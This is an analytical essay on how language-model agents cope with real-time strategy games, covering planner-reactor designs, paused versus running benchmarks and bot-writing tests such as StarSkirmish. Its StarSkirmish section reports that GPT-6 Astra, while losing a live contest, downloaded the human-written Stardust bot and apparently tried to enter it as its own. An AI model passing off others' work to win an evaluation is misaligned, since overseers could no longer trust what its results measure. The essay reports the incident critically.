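2. The game keeps running. Towards the end of each step, V3 receives the latest state of the game, together with whatever R1 has written so far.
3. V3 chooses one move before the step ends. Its prompt warns that R1's notes may be out of date and tells it to use them as a reference, not as an order.
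4. The game takes its step. R1 carries on with the same thought, and V3 repeats the process in the next step.

V3 can read R1's plan before it is finished. In the game of Snake where the reactive agent trapped itself, R1 was still reasoning about a position from two steps earlier, but it had already found that going for the nearest apple led to a collision and that the snake could safely leave that apple for later. V3 read this, checked it against the current position and headed for a safer apple.

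AgileThinker scored 0.88 on the easy games, about the same as the reactive agent, and 0.50 on the hard ones, where it did far better. Its score also fell much less than the planning agent's as the time limit tightened, though the planning agent scored slightly higher at 32,000 tokens per step.

V3's token budget has to be set in advance. If the budget is too small, V3 can't finish its answer, and if it's too large, V3 has to start earlier in the step, when R1 has written less, and then sits idle after choosing its move. With 8,000 tokens per step, the best budget was about 5,000 in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games, roughly the length of V3's longer answers when nothing cut them off. Schneider and colleagues object to methods like this one that fix the ratio of thinking to acting in advance.

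Running two models at once also takes more computing power, which could have explained the better scores. Wen and colleagues checked this by making the two threads take turns, so that together they wrote no more tokens than a single agent. AgileThinker's score fell from 0.84 to 0.72 in Freeway and from 0.92 to 0.85 in Overcooked, but rose from 0.54 to 0.58 in Snake. It still beat both single agents in all three games.

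They also ran the games in real time, with six minutes per step, using DeepSeek's own servers. AgileThinker came first in all three games. It beat the reactive agent by 0.88 to 0.24 in Freeway and by 0.89 to 0.57 in Overcooked, but only by 0.45 to 0.37 in Snake. The planning agent came last each time, scoring at most 0.12. The agents ranked in the same order with 8,000 tokens per step, so counting tokens seems to be a fair substitute for measuring time.

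AgileThinker's advantage shrank with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which served as the planner with thinking on and as the reactive agent with thinking off. On hard games with 4,000 tokens per step, AgileThinker averaged 0.39 and the reactive agent alone 0.42. Under that much pressure, the planner's notes apparently arrive too late or too incomplete to help. With 32,000 tokens per step, the planner alone beat AgileThinker in Snake, 0.74 to 0.57. So AgileThinker helps most between those extremes.

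Codex's subagents in Brood War split the work by subject, whereas AgileThinker's threads work on the same decision at different speeds. A Brood War version could have one session plan the build-up while another handled attacks and read the plan as it developed. That might have kept some of the Zealots from marching off alone, though nobody seems to have tried it in these games.

### Cutting a thought short

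A simpler idea is to let a strong model reason and stop it when time runs out. Wen and colleagues tried this with R1 and a 4,000-token limit, and it averaged 0.01. V3, which didn't reason at length, scored 0.39. R1 mostly made useful moves only when its reasoning fit within the limit, and otherwise the agent usually made no move.

A looser limit of 8,000 tokens lowered R1's scores much less. R1 averaged 0.29 at medium difficulty and scored 0.66 in Overcooked, well above V3's 0.37, but it still scored zero in Freeway.

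Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash often exceeded its built-in thinking budget. In Freeway, it scored 0.93 with a budget of 32,000 tokens, 0.09 with 8,000 and 0 with 4,000. With thinking switched off, it scored 0.12.

When a model runs out of tokens before it finishes reasoning, though, an immediate answer is often better than none. In *System Switch* (2026), a fast model keeps playing while a slower one reasons, typically for 9 to 29 seconds. If the slower model goes over 4,000 tokens, the software prompts it to answer without reasoning. Google's Gemma 4 ran out of tokens on 199 of 600 test questions about game situations, and prompting it for an immediate answer in those cases raised its accuracy from 50% to 61%. Accuracy here means agreement with a rule-based program, which isn't always right.

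In Brood War Bench, lowering a model's reasoning effort was a milder remedy than cutting its reasoning off. Lower effort encourages the model to reason less from the start, so it can still reach a decision by itself.

### When a thought repays its delay

Suppose that thinking longer raises the chance of a good order from 42% to 58%, the same improvement that Sol made on Tang and colleagues' paused tasks. Suppose also that a good order has a half-life h, meaning that after h seconds there is an even chance that it no longer fits the game. An extra delay of d seconds then pays off if:

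0.58 × 2^(−d/h) > 0.42, or d < h × log₂(0.58/0.42) ≈ 0.47 × h

The extra thinking has to take less than about half the order's half-life. If an order to hit a moving Zealot has a half-life of one second, the model can think for about another half a second, or 23 tokens at 50 tokens a second. If a decision about which technology to build has a half-life of five minutes, the model can think for more than two minutes longer, or about 7,000 tokens. These half-lives are guesses, and the formula leaves out the effect of idle buildings, but the difference between the two limits is very large.

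An agent loses little by planning while a full production queue keeps its buildings busy, but it needs to think much more briefly when a Probe attacks its mineral line.

A single effort setting for the whole game can't make that distinction unless the model adjusts its own thinking from one decision to the next. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) trains game-playing agents to do this. The agents search through possible future moves, as chess programs do, and aren't language models. They learn how much to search for each decision while the game keeps moving. Deciding how long to think also takes time, so a language model that writes three paragraphs about whether a Probe is urgent uses up the time it was trying to save.

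## How do agents cope with the clock in other real-time games?

Most tests of language models in real-time strategy games pause the game while the model thinks. These tests can measure how well agents play when slow thinking carries no penalty, but not how much it would hurt them in a game that keeps running. Some agents built for these tests can also keep their soldiers busy between model calls, which would help in a game that doesn't pause.

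### Which games wait?

Kim and colleagues deliberately pause RTSGameBench to measure strategy rather than reaction speed. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces a shooter game that keeps running. It describes LLM-PySC2, a StarCraft II test, as turn-based. Ma and colleagues' pseudocode for TextStarCraft II, the 2023 text version of StarCraft II, advances the game only after the model has answered.

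*SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced another StarCraft II test, SC2Arena, which almost certainly pauses the game while the model decides. The model makes a decision at every step, and 20 steps last 30 seconds, so each step lasts 1.5 seconds. The models wrote between about 1,300 and 2,300 tokens per decision, so they would have needed to write at least 860 tokens a second to keep up with a running game.

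SwarmBrain, a StarCraft II agent from 2024, probably played in a running game, since part of it acts without waiting for the model.

| Test or agent | Does the game run while the model thinks? | Who controls single units? | How often does the software call the model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextStarCraft II | No, going by its pseudocode | Scripts | Once every few steps |
| SwarmBrain | Probably | Rule-based reflexes and the model's group orders | Twice per planning cycle |
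| LLM-PySC2 | No | The model | Several times per step, including once for each squad |
| SC2Arena | Almost certainly not | The model | Every 1.5 seconds of game time |
| RTSGameBench | No | The game itself and plans for groups | Every minute or every 3 seconds of game time |
| ROAR | Yes | The model, with one character each | As soon as it has finished its last answer |

### Scripts and reflexes

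TextStarCraft II leaves only the large decisions to the model. At each step, the software condenses the game state into a short summary of resources, units, buildings and visible enemies, usually with fixed rules, which are faster than another model call. After a few steps, the model receives the summaries together. It reviews the situation, considers both sides' strategies and writes a list of actions, which the software queues and carries out one per step. The model can order a photon cannon, but scripts decide where to put it and which targets the soldiers attack.

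With this method, GPT-3.5 won 11 of 20 games and GPT-4 won 12 of 20 against the game's built-in opponent at the fifth of its ten difficulty levels. A more elaborate prompt, which led the model through several stages of analysis, raised GPT-3.5's win rate at that level from zero to 50%. But if the game waits for the model, the extra reasoning uses no game time, so this result doesn't show that such a prompt would help in Brood War.

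Ma and colleagues also held real-time matches against people. They used a model with 1.8 billion parameters, trained on GPT-3.5's games to output actions without reasoning, so that it could run on a home computer. It won all ten games against a new player, five of ten against a Gold league player, and none of twenty against a grandmaster and a professional.

That record is surprisingly good compared with Swerdlow's opinion that a human beginner could beat even GPT-6 Astra at Brood War. The tiny model was hardly a better strategist than Astra. Models trained this way mostly mass-produced one type of soldier, the Stalker, while the scripts controlled the fighting. The scripts probably explain much of the result, although the games differ and there was only one new player.

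SwarmBrain also uses a program for the fast work, but lets the model control more of the army. As Kim and colleagues describe it, one model call sets the strategy and a second turns it into commands. The "ReflexNet", a set of simple rules, runs alongside them and responds to events immediately. One rule makes a damaged soldier retreat when an enemy is near. AgileThinker also pairs slow and fast thinking, but its fast half is a language model, while SwarmBrain's reflexes use no tokens.

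A reflex could have dealt with the lone Probes that held up so many Brood War agents. A rule such as "if one enemy worker enters the base, send two workers to chase it off" would take effect within a few frames while the model kept planning. But a programmer has to think of the rule beforehand.

### More control for the model

LLM-PySC2 divides the work among several model sessions that run in separate threads. A commander decides where the army should go, a developer runs the economy, a builder places buildings, and each squad has its own session for moving and fighting. The commander's messages reach the squads at the next step. Codex's subagents divided the work similarly in Brood War but hardly communicated, so a fixed channel like this might have helped them.

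SC2Arena also lets the model control individual units. Every soldier and building has a number, so an order might tell Stalker 434 to attack building 249. The software lists neighbouring units next to each other because models are poor at inferring from coordinates which buildings belong together. It groups the workers into one entry to keep the text short.

Direct control leaves much more room for error, so Shen and colleagues built an agent, StarEvolve, that checks its orders before sending them:

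1. A planner writes commands in ordinary language, such as "Build a Barracks".
2. A verifier, also a language model, compares the commands with a list of rules and sends back any that break them.
3. An executor turns the approved commands into exact orders for numbered units.
4. A second verifier checks that the orders are valid and that the player can afford them.

With a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, the full agent won 55% of its games against the "Very Hard" built-in AI, compared with 2% without the planner and verifiers. Training on its own best games raised the win rate to 73%.

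The rule list gives the agent a lot of knowledge. It includes "Supply is low! Build a Pylon immediately", which appears when supply runs short, and a warning that the enemy will attack fiercely at three minutes. A Brood War agent has to notice low supply by itself and scout to discover a coming attack.

The agent would also be very slow in a running game. Training shortened its decisions from about 2,340 tokens to 1,430, but at 50 tokens a second each one would still take 29 seconds, or about nineteen of SC2Arena's steps. Each verifier improves the orders but delays them further, and in a paused game only the improvement affects the result.

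### Plans that run between calls

RTSGameBench uses Beyond All Reason, an open-source game on a much larger scale than StarCraft. A player can have up to 2,000 units, and the largest official map has about 64 times the area of StarCraft II's largest. The game also automates more routine work. Soldiers choose their own targets, builders work through queued jobs, and factories can repeat their production queues. A repeating queue would prevent much of the time that production buildings sit idle under slow agents in Brood War.

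Because the software calls the model only once a minute in full games, an agent needs orders that stay useful for a whole minute. Kim and colleagues built RTSGameAgent around this problem:

1. The game pauses. The model reads a log of events since the last call, such as enemy sightings and lost units, and works them into a running summary of the match.
2. The model looks at the summary, the minimap, up to four close-up pictures and a text description. It orders buildings and units, sorts its soldiers into groups and writes a plan for each group.
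3. The game resumes, and ordinary software carries out the plans without calling the model.
4. The model gets its next call after a minute, or earlier in an emergency. An emergency means that the number of visible enemies has risen by at least half, the army has shrunk by at least 30%, or the player's commander has lost more than half its health. For the first two, the change must also be at least five units.

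A plan works like a small flow chart. At each step, the group moves to a place and fights whatever it meets, moves without fighting, or stays put. It goes on to the next command when its units have finished their orders, their average health has dropped too low, the group has become too small, or a set time has passed.

One plan might send a group to a meeting point, then to the enemy base once all its units have finished moving, with a retreat if their health gets too low. The soldiers would then set off together, which Codex's Zealots often failed to do. But a plan can't respond to what other groups are doing, and no condition covers a group getting larger, so waiting until there are ten units would still need another model call.

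In duels against the built-in AI at Normal difficulty, RTSGameAgent won 43% of its games using Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its win rate fell to 20% without the memory, 13% without the plans, and 7% without groups. Removing the emergency calls lowered it to 33%, a difference of three games in 30 that could easily be luck.

The older designs did worse with the same model and the same time between calls:

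| Duels won | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextStarCraft II's method | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| LLM-PySC2 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| SwarmBrain | 80% | 23% | 13% |
| RTSGameAgent | 100% | 43% | 30% |
| Humans | 100% | 100% | 100% |

RTSGameAgent also won 14 of 20 games against SwarmBrain, and it won the most duels with two other models. But Kim and colleagues had to rebuild the older agents for Beyond All Reason, a game they weren't made for. SwarmBrain kept only its retreat reflex, because its other reflexes dealt with things that game doesn't have. In the rebuilt version of TextStarCraft II's method, the army didn't attack until the twentieth minute, and that delay alone could have made it lose many games.

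People played ten games per setting through the same interface as the agents and won every duel. Their lowest win rate was 70%, in four-player free-for-alls at Hard difficulty. No agent won more than 20% of its free-for-alls at any difficulty, or more than 20% of its games in a team of three against four. The agents had unlimited time for each decision, so slow thinking can't explain these losses. Some losses in Brood War may also have causes other than slow thinking.

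### Grok with a regular call

Grok 4.6 did much better here than its Brood War results suggest. With RTSGameAgent's harness, it won 73% of its duels at Easy difficulty, compared with 57% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 20% for GPT-5.6 Luna. With 30 games each, luck could explain the gap to Terra but not the larger gap to Luna. In Brood War, Luna and Terra each had an entrant in the top ten and Grok had none.

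Grok also did well at managing production and income, which it had neglected most in Brood War. In a mini-game about reaching targets for both within ten minutes, it won 83% of its games at medium difficulty, more than any other model. It was much weaker at moving soldiers between several points under attack, winning 13% of its games compared with 60% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

This isn't a controlled comparison, because the games and harnesses differ and the effort settings may too. But it fits the explanation that Grok's Brood War agents stood idle for long stretches. In RTSGameBench, the software calls the model every minute, whether or not the model requests an update. Grok could evidently build an economy and an army when something kept prompting it.

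### How long can an agent go between calls?

Kim and colleagues tested how the game time between calls affects RTSGameAgent's win rate. They ran the agent with Gemini 3.7 Flash in six settings at medium difficulty and played 30 games at each interval. In every setting, the win rate was about the same at the two shortest intervals and fell at longer ones, most steeply in full games.

They chose their standard intervals from the flat part of these curves. Full games and two mini-games about planning used one call a minute, and Gemini won 43% of its duels and 67% and 47% of the planning mini-games. Three mini-games about battles and sudden attacks, which last only 30 seconds, needed a call every three seconds. Gemini won 60%, 40% and 43% of those.

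At 50 tokens a second, an agent can generate 3,000 tokens in a minute and 150 in three seconds. RTSGameBench pauses the game while the agent thinks, so new orders always fit the current state of the game. In a running game, orders that took 3,000 tokens to produce would already be a minute out of date. The test therefore measures the effect of acting rarely but not of acting late, and its results don't show that a Brood War agent with good group plans can safely think for 3,000 tokens as long as nobody attacks.

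Emergency calls in RTSGameBench have the same limitation. The game stops as soon as the army starts dying, and the new plan takes effect immediately. In Brood War, a plan that took 40 seconds to write might arrive after the battle.

### A game that doesn't wait

ROAR measures how much acting late hurts an agent's performance. Wang and colleagues note that earlier real-time tests, including VideoGameBench, mostly involve a single agent, so they built a shooter for up to four agents. In the cooperative level, four characters collect coins while gun turrets shoot at them. In another level all four fight each other, and in a third they fight in teams of two. In the last level, one character collects coins alone. A game lasts at most five minutes, and scores run from 0 to 1.

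The game and each model run in separate threads. The game advances one step every 250 or 40 milliseconds, depending on the setting, and a character without a new action does nothing. As soon as a model answers, it gets the latest picture and text and starts on its next action. The researchers switched off the models' long reasoning, so their delays in answering are short compared with those in Brood War.

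These are average scores in the cooperative level over 20 runs, with the same model controlling all four characters:

| Player | Typical response time | Game waits | Step every 250 ms | Step every 40 ms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.2 s | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
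| Rule-based bot | almost none | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was by far the best player when the game paused for the models to respond. In real time, two open models running on a local machine overtook it, and a simple bot beat them all. A ranking from a paused game can therefore be badly wrong for real-time play.

In the four-way fight, however, Gemini still came first at the fastest setting because its main rivals were slow too, though its score fell from 0.82 to 0.54. The weakest models' scores even rose slightly because their stronger opponents played worse. Slow opponents may also have protected Astra's record in Brood War.

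To isolate the effect of delay, Wang and colleagues held back Qwen 3.5 27B's answers for a fixed time. The game advanced one step every 250 milliseconds, and the model's opponents in the fights were rule-based bots.

| Added delay | Average score | Steps with a new action | Shots that hit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.33 | 74% | 27% |
| 0.25 s | 0.29 | 49% | 25% |
| 1 s | 0.18 | 20% | 14% |
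| 3 s | 0.12 | 8% | 7% |

The model and its instructions were the same throughout, so the delay itself caused the decline. The model's shots also became less accurate, presumably because the target had moved, so the decline wasn't only due to the model taking fewer actions.

Elaborate harnesses had the same problem. One that gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a memory and several rounds of reasoning per action raised its typical response time from 3.2 to 5.9 seconds. The harness helped a lot when the game waited, barely helped at 250 milliseconds and did harm at 40. The small Qwen 3.5 9B gained from the same harness at 250 milliseconds because its response time rose only from about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. StarEvolve's verifiers and LLM-PySC2's squad sessions might likewise be worth their delay only with a very fast model.

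Training in a paused game carried over to real-time play to some extent. After the small model Gemma 4 E4B practised the single-player level with the game waiting, its score rose from 0.06 to 0.17 in that setting and from zero to 0.14 at 250 milliseconds. But in Schneider and colleagues' games, an agent trained in games that waited became almost useless under high time pressure. Gemma probably avoided this because it answered in well under a tenth of a second without reasoning at length, so the training had no habit of slow reasoning to reinforce.

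How much delay matters also depends heavily on the task. Wang and colleagues put the same kind of clock into two other games, with Gemini 3.1 Pro playing from pictures alone. When the games advanced one step every 40 milliseconds instead of waiting for the model, Gemini's success rate fell from 70% to 5% in the shooter, but only from 45% to 40% in a building game, and it stayed at 55% in a cooking game. Brood War combines both kinds of task, since building up a base is closer to the building game and defending it is closer to the shooter.

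## Can a model write its play in advance instead?

When the shooter game in Wang and colleagues' tests ran without pausing for its players, a simple rule-based bot beat every language model. A language model can also write such a bot. It then reasons before the match, when a long pause loses no frames, and only the finished program plays. Wen and colleagues' simpler games included a small version of this, where a model could write its plan as code.

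A Brood War bot might contain rules like these:

```
on every frame:
    if an enemy worker is in the base, send two workers to chase it
    if a Gateway is idle and there are 100 minerals, train a Zealot
    if ten Zealots are waiting at the meeting point, attack
```

These rules would deal with several of the worst faults in Swerdlow's games, but a real bot needs far more code because each rule leaves questions open. For example, the programmer still has to decide where the meeting point is and what the first eight Zealots do if the enemy attacks before the other two arrive.

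### How little time a bot has

Under AIIDE's *Tournament Rules* for its 2025 bot competition, a bot should spend no more than 42 milliseconds on a frame, the length of a frame at "Fastest". It loses the game if any of these happens:

- One frame takes longer than 10 seconds.
- Ten frames take longer than 1 second each.
- 320 frames take longer than 55 milliseconds each.

A game can last at most 86,400 frames, or an hour at 24 frames a second, so 320 frames are less than 0.4% of that limit.

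The limits are necessary because the game waits for a bot's code to finish before moving to the next frame. Without them, a bot could hold up both players for minutes while it searched through possible moves. In that sense, a bot tournament is a synchronous environment with very little time for each step.

A normal frame is far too short for a language model to respond in. A programmer could reserve the longer delays for the model, giving it nine ten-second pauses. At 50 tokens a second, that is enough for 4,500 tokens in the whole game. But AIIDE forbids internet access, so the model would have to run on the tournament's own computer.

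Even strong bots sometimes exceed the time limits. In one AIIDE tournament, BananaBrain did so in 97 of its 1,350 games and still came second.

### One hour at the keyboard

In StarSkirmish Bench, Kai McPheeters gives each language model one hour to write a Protoss bot in C++. The model starts with a skeleton bot that only mines minerals. It also gets the source code of three demo bots and two standard libraries, one for simulating fights and one for analysing maps.

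The model can compile its bot and play practice games with it. After each game it can read a summary, a transcript and the bot's own log, then change the code and try again. In the September round, the transcripts included build timings, fight summaries and an account of the economy. When the hour is up, the harness automatically takes whatever is in the folder, so a model halfway through a rewrite may end up with a bot that doesn't compile.

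In the October round, McPheeters sorted the practice opponents into five tiers. The lowest tier has the three demo bots, and the next two each have three mid-ranked human-written bots. BananaBrain and Locutus are in the fourth tier, and Stardust and PurpleWave are in the top tier. Stardust won almost 96% of its games in the tournament where BananaBrain came second.

Each model writes five bots, taking an hour for each. Each bot plays all 13 bots on the roster six times on each of three maps (Heartbreak Ridge, Benzene and Destination), for a total of 5 × 13 × 18 = 1,170 games per model.

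The models practise against the same thirteen bots they face in the final games. Those games start from fresh random seeds, so a model can't memorise a game, but it can tune its bot to these opponents and maps. Human bot authors study their rivals too, and AIIDE publishes the source code of all entries. Still, a good score doesn't show how the bot would do against an opponent the model had never practised against.

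The maps also make the game somewhat easier for the models. All three have only two starting positions, so a bot can locate the enemy's main base without scouting.

### From the first version to the second

McPheeters published v0.1 on 26 September 2026 and v0.2 on 15 October, and changed most of the set-up in between:

| | v0.1, September | v0.2, October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 10 | 9 |
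| Harness | The same one for every model | Each company's own |
| Reasoning effort | High | The highest each model offers |
| Human-written opponents | 9 | 10 |
| Do the models' bots play each other? | Yes | No |
| Games per pair | 6 | 18 |
| Score | Calculated from Elo ratings | Plain win rate |

In September, the models shared a harness that gave them a command line, a text editor, a note-keeping tool, and subagents for research. The October harnesses included Codex and Claude Code, and each harness condensed the model's earlier text once that text reached about 250,000 tokens.

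The September score needs some explaining. McPheeters first fitted Elo ratings to all the games among the 62 entrants. A bot with rating R then has this chance of beating an opponent with rating Rᵢ:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rᵢ − R)/400))

A bot rated 400 points above its opponent therefore has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning. G(R) is the average of these chances against the twelve human-written and demo bots. The last step stretches the result so that the weakest demo bot, Four Gate Dragoon, scores 0 and Stardust scores 100:

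score = 100 × (G(R) − G(Four Gate Dragoon)) / (G(Stardust) − G(Four Gate Dragoon))

In October, a model's score was the average win rate of its five bots, from 0 (lost every game) to 100 (won every game). A model could score 50 in one round and 40 in the other without getting worse.

The fixed roster also avoids the near-copy problem that Brood War Bench has with its Codex systems. In September, near-copies could still affect the ratings because 50 of the 62 entrants were model-written bots that played one another. McPheeters can now add a new model without replaying the old games.

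### Astra first, but far behind Stardust

GPT-6 Astra came first in October, clearly ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol, which cost just over a tenth as much per run. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with scores between 37 and 39. Meta's Muse Wonder Full came seventh. The other three models were GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5.

The order of the three models in the middle means very little. The 18-point spread among Gemini's bots suggests a standard deviation of about 8 points between runs, so the average of five runs could easily be three or four points higher or lower next time.

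A score of 38 may also sound better than it is, because three of the thirteen opponents are demo bots. If a model beat those every time, it would have 23 points before winning a single game against a human-written bot. To reach 38, it would then need to win only about 19% of its games against the other ten:

(0.38 × 13 − 3) / 10 ≈ 0.19

Even Astra won only 7% of its games against Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, or about 19 of 270. McPheeters took this as a sign that scores on the benchmark could still rise a lot, and noted that human-written bots normally compete in significantly harder conditions.

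He also acknowledged that the one-hour limit affects the result. Stardust dates from 2020, so its author could spend far longer on it than the models had. Astra couldn't catch up in an hour, but we can't tell from its 7% how far it would get in a week. In September, McPheeters announced plans for versions with much longer runs, though v0.2 still appears to be the latest.

### Practising against bots that win

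The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest bots on the roster. Astra, Sol and Gemini started playing these bots early in the hour, while still losing. Muse Wonder Full, Haiku and Luna rarely or never played them.

Hard practice may make a better bot, since losing to Stardust can expose weaknesses that a demo bot never would, and the seven strong bots make up more than half of the final exam. But better programmers may simply choose harder opponents, and would have done well anyway. Fable scored 37 while practising almost entirely against weaker bots, so hard practice evidently isn't essential.

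McPheeters could test this by having every model play the same number of practice games against strong bots. If Haiku and Luna caught up a little, the choice of opponents would be part of the reason they were behind. If they kept losing without learning much, it probably wouldn't be.

### What else good bot writers are good at

McPheeters compared the scores with other benchmarks using Spearman's ρ, which measures how similar two rankings are, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. In October, ρ was only 0.26 for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where Astra tied for fourth among these nine models.

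StarSkirmish results still agreed well with those from Vals IOI, a set of olympiad programming problems that models solve in C++, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. In September they had also agreed closely with results from Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding test, but they no longer did. Sonnet and Muse Wonder Full ranked near the top in Terminal-Bench 4.0 but near the bottom in StarSkirmish.

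McPheeters suggests that developers may have tuned their models for the best-known benchmarks, while less popular tests still measure a more general ability to do long and difficult programming tasks. That may be right, but nine models are very few for this kind of comparison. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula for nine models is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (9 × (9² − 1)) = 1 − Σd² / 120

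A single model that comes second on one list and eighth on the other lowers the rank correlation by 36/120, or 0.3. Two such models could reduce a strong correlation to almost none. The models, harnesses and effort settings also changed between the rounds, so the weaker agreement with Terminal-Bench could have several causes.

McPheeters also offers StarSkirmish as a training environment, together with the company Good Start Labs. If developers used it that way, they could end up tuning their models to StarSkirmish as well.

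### The day Astra fetched Stardust

On 2 October, between the two rounds, StarSkirmish hosted a contest that people could watch live, in which Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 faced each other and a bot called Pluto. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (Kotzer, 2026) reports that Astra had been struggling all day when it downloaded Stardust, written by Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen.

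McPheeters responded publicly that he was "rolling back GPT-6 Astra's code so its not contaminated" and would let it continue. His post confirms that he found and removed something that didn't belong in the code, but not whether Stardust had already played a game in Astra's place.

The press reports disagree on whether Stardust actually played. Kotzer writes that Astra "tagged in" Stardust, and the Polish technology site Spider's Web, in *Model OpenAI dostał lanie w grze. Potem zrobił coś bardzo ludzkiego* (2026), reports that Astra ran it as its own bot. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) gives the same version but calls the switch "alleged". In Kicevski's *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (2026), Astra only "tried" to use it. All four accounts report the download, but confirming that Stardust played would require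 a game record.

It's also unclear whether Astra broke a written rule. In McPheeters' description of the September benchmark, each model writes a bot, and no rule allows or forbids downloading code. Kicevski argues that the task was to build a bot, not to import a finished one, and that is surely what McPheeters intended. Models can use some code written by other people, since they all start with the demo bots and libraries. But if Astra enters Stardust, which Nielsen wrote, the contest measures Nielsen's programming ability.

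The incident doesn't cast doubt on the published scores, because the September results were already out and the agents had no internet access in October. McPheeters doesn't say whether he cut off access because of the incident.

A few hours after the rollback, McPheeters reported that Astra could now beat top-tier bots. Spider's Web describes these as wins with Astra's own code. But if Astra had read Stardust's source code after downloading it, the later version may still have benefited, because restoring the old code wouldn't by itself remove what Astra had learned.

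Those wins are consistent with Astra's 7% win rate in the October benchmark. Astra had far more than an hour to improve its bot in the live contest, and beating a strong bot once is much easier than beating it regularly. A bot that wins 7% of its games has a 77% chance of winning at least once in twenty attempts.

### Pluto, a network that never pauses

Europa Press' *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas para intentar vencer* (2026) reported that by 5 October Astra had beaten all the other high-level bots except Pluto. The contest was still going on then, so Pluto may have lost later.

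*Pluto* describes the Pluto bot as a single neural network trained by reinforcement learning in games against itself. It plays all three races and handles both macro and micro without scripts for either. People wrote Stardust's strategy but not Pluto's, though the press calls Pluto a human-made bot.

Pluto chooses an action every six frames, which is almost four times a second at the "Fastest" speed. Each choice takes about 15 milliseconds on a modern graphics card, well under the length of one frame, so Pluto can keep up with the game throughout the match.

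Pluto's developer gives no win rate or rating, so there is no good measure of its strength. It outlasted the other bots against Astra, which suggests that it is strong, but Europa Press doesn't report how many games they played. Like AlphaStar, Pluto can only play its one game.

Pluto does keep one simple record between games: its wins and losses with each opening against each opponent. It chooses its next opening with a "bandit", a method that mostly picks what has worked so far but occasionally tries something else in case it works better.

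### When the plan no longer fits

StarSkirmish also limits a model's time, but delay does much less harm than in a live match. A model that thinks for ten minutes uses a sixth of its hour, but nobody attacks its base in the meantime. The model takes no part once the match starts, so the test measures how well it can program, learn from practice games and divide up its time beforehand.

The finished bot can still respond to what it sees if the model wrote a rule for the situation beforehand. Suppose the bot with the three rules above faces a photon rush. Two workers chase the enemy Probe but fail to catch it, and it starts building cannons beside the base. Nine Zealots could destroy the cannons before they are finished, but the bot keeps the Zealots at the meeting point because it is waiting for a tenth. A human player would notice that the plan no longer made sense, but the bot needs another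 rule to attack early.

The model could add that rule after losing a practice game, which is the sort of learning that StarSkirmish rewards. Bots can also adjust between tournament games. AIIDE lets them save files and read them in later rounds, and Steamhammer uses its records to find openings that work against a particular opponent. In LLM Skirmish (2026), a test in which models write code for real-time strategy games, the models can change their strategies between the five rounds. None of this requires a model to change its strategy during a match.

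A combined test could require that. As in SwarmBrain, a program would do the fast work, while the model watched the match and changed a few settings, such as how many Zealots to collect before attacking. Playing the same bot with and without the model's changes would then show how much the model's decisions during the match helped.

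## What do the games show about the reliability of agents?

An agent is capable of a task if it can do it when things go well, and reliable if it does it every time, under changed conditions and by the deadline. Codex's subagents rarely coordinated their attacks without Swerdlow's help, so Codex was capable of a coordinated attack but not reliable at it.

The definition of reliability should include the deadline because a correct order is useless if it arrives after the base has fallen. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) likewise ask whether a system does its job dependably over a stated period and range of operating conditions. They list both slow responses and wrong predictions as technical failures.

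### Measuring reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, offer a more detailed framework, which they adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It has four parts:

- Consistency means getting similar results, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when repeating a task.
- Robustness means coping with faulty tools, a changed interface or differently worded instructions.
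- Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence matches its chance of success.
- Safety means rarely breaking rules, and doing little harm when it does.

Twelve metrics cover the four parts. To measure how consistent an agent's results are, the researchers run each task several times, take the share p of successful runs, and average this over all tasks:

consistency of results = (2p − 1)²

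An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1 for consistency, while one that succeeds in four scores only 0.36. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, so one that lost every game of Brood War would get a perfect consistency score.

The researchers tested 15 models on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved only slightly, and accuracy much more. The newest models were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so Swerdlow's strongest players may do better. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order. That could matter a lot in Brood War, where building a Factory before the first soldiers can lose the game.

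Swerdlow's tournament measures very little of the agents' reliability. Each pair apparently played only one game, so the tournament can't show how consistent the results are. The opponents varied, but not in a way that would isolate the effect of any one change. Swerdlow reports no tests with reworded prompts or failing tools, and doesn't report asking the agents to predict their own chances. The tournament also hardly tests safety, because losing a base in the game harms nobody.

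The game does test whether an agent acts in time, which none of the twelve metrics covers. Running time affects consistency only through how much it varies between runs. An agent that always took exactly 40 seconds to respond would get a perfect score for running time, even if a Zealot was attacking its workers. A deadline metric would fit the framework well, since Rabanser and colleagues mention that US regulators set mandatory response times for computers in nuclear reactors.

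### Five kinds of failure

The failures in these games fall into five kinds, and a test that waits for the agent would hide some of them completely.

| Failure | Example | Would a test that waits reveal it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed deadline | Agents think for dozens of seconds about a lone Probe | No |
| Lapse in watching | Grok sends six batches of orders in 43 minutes | Only if the agent has to decide when to look |
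| Action on a stale state | A snake follows an old plan into a wall | No |
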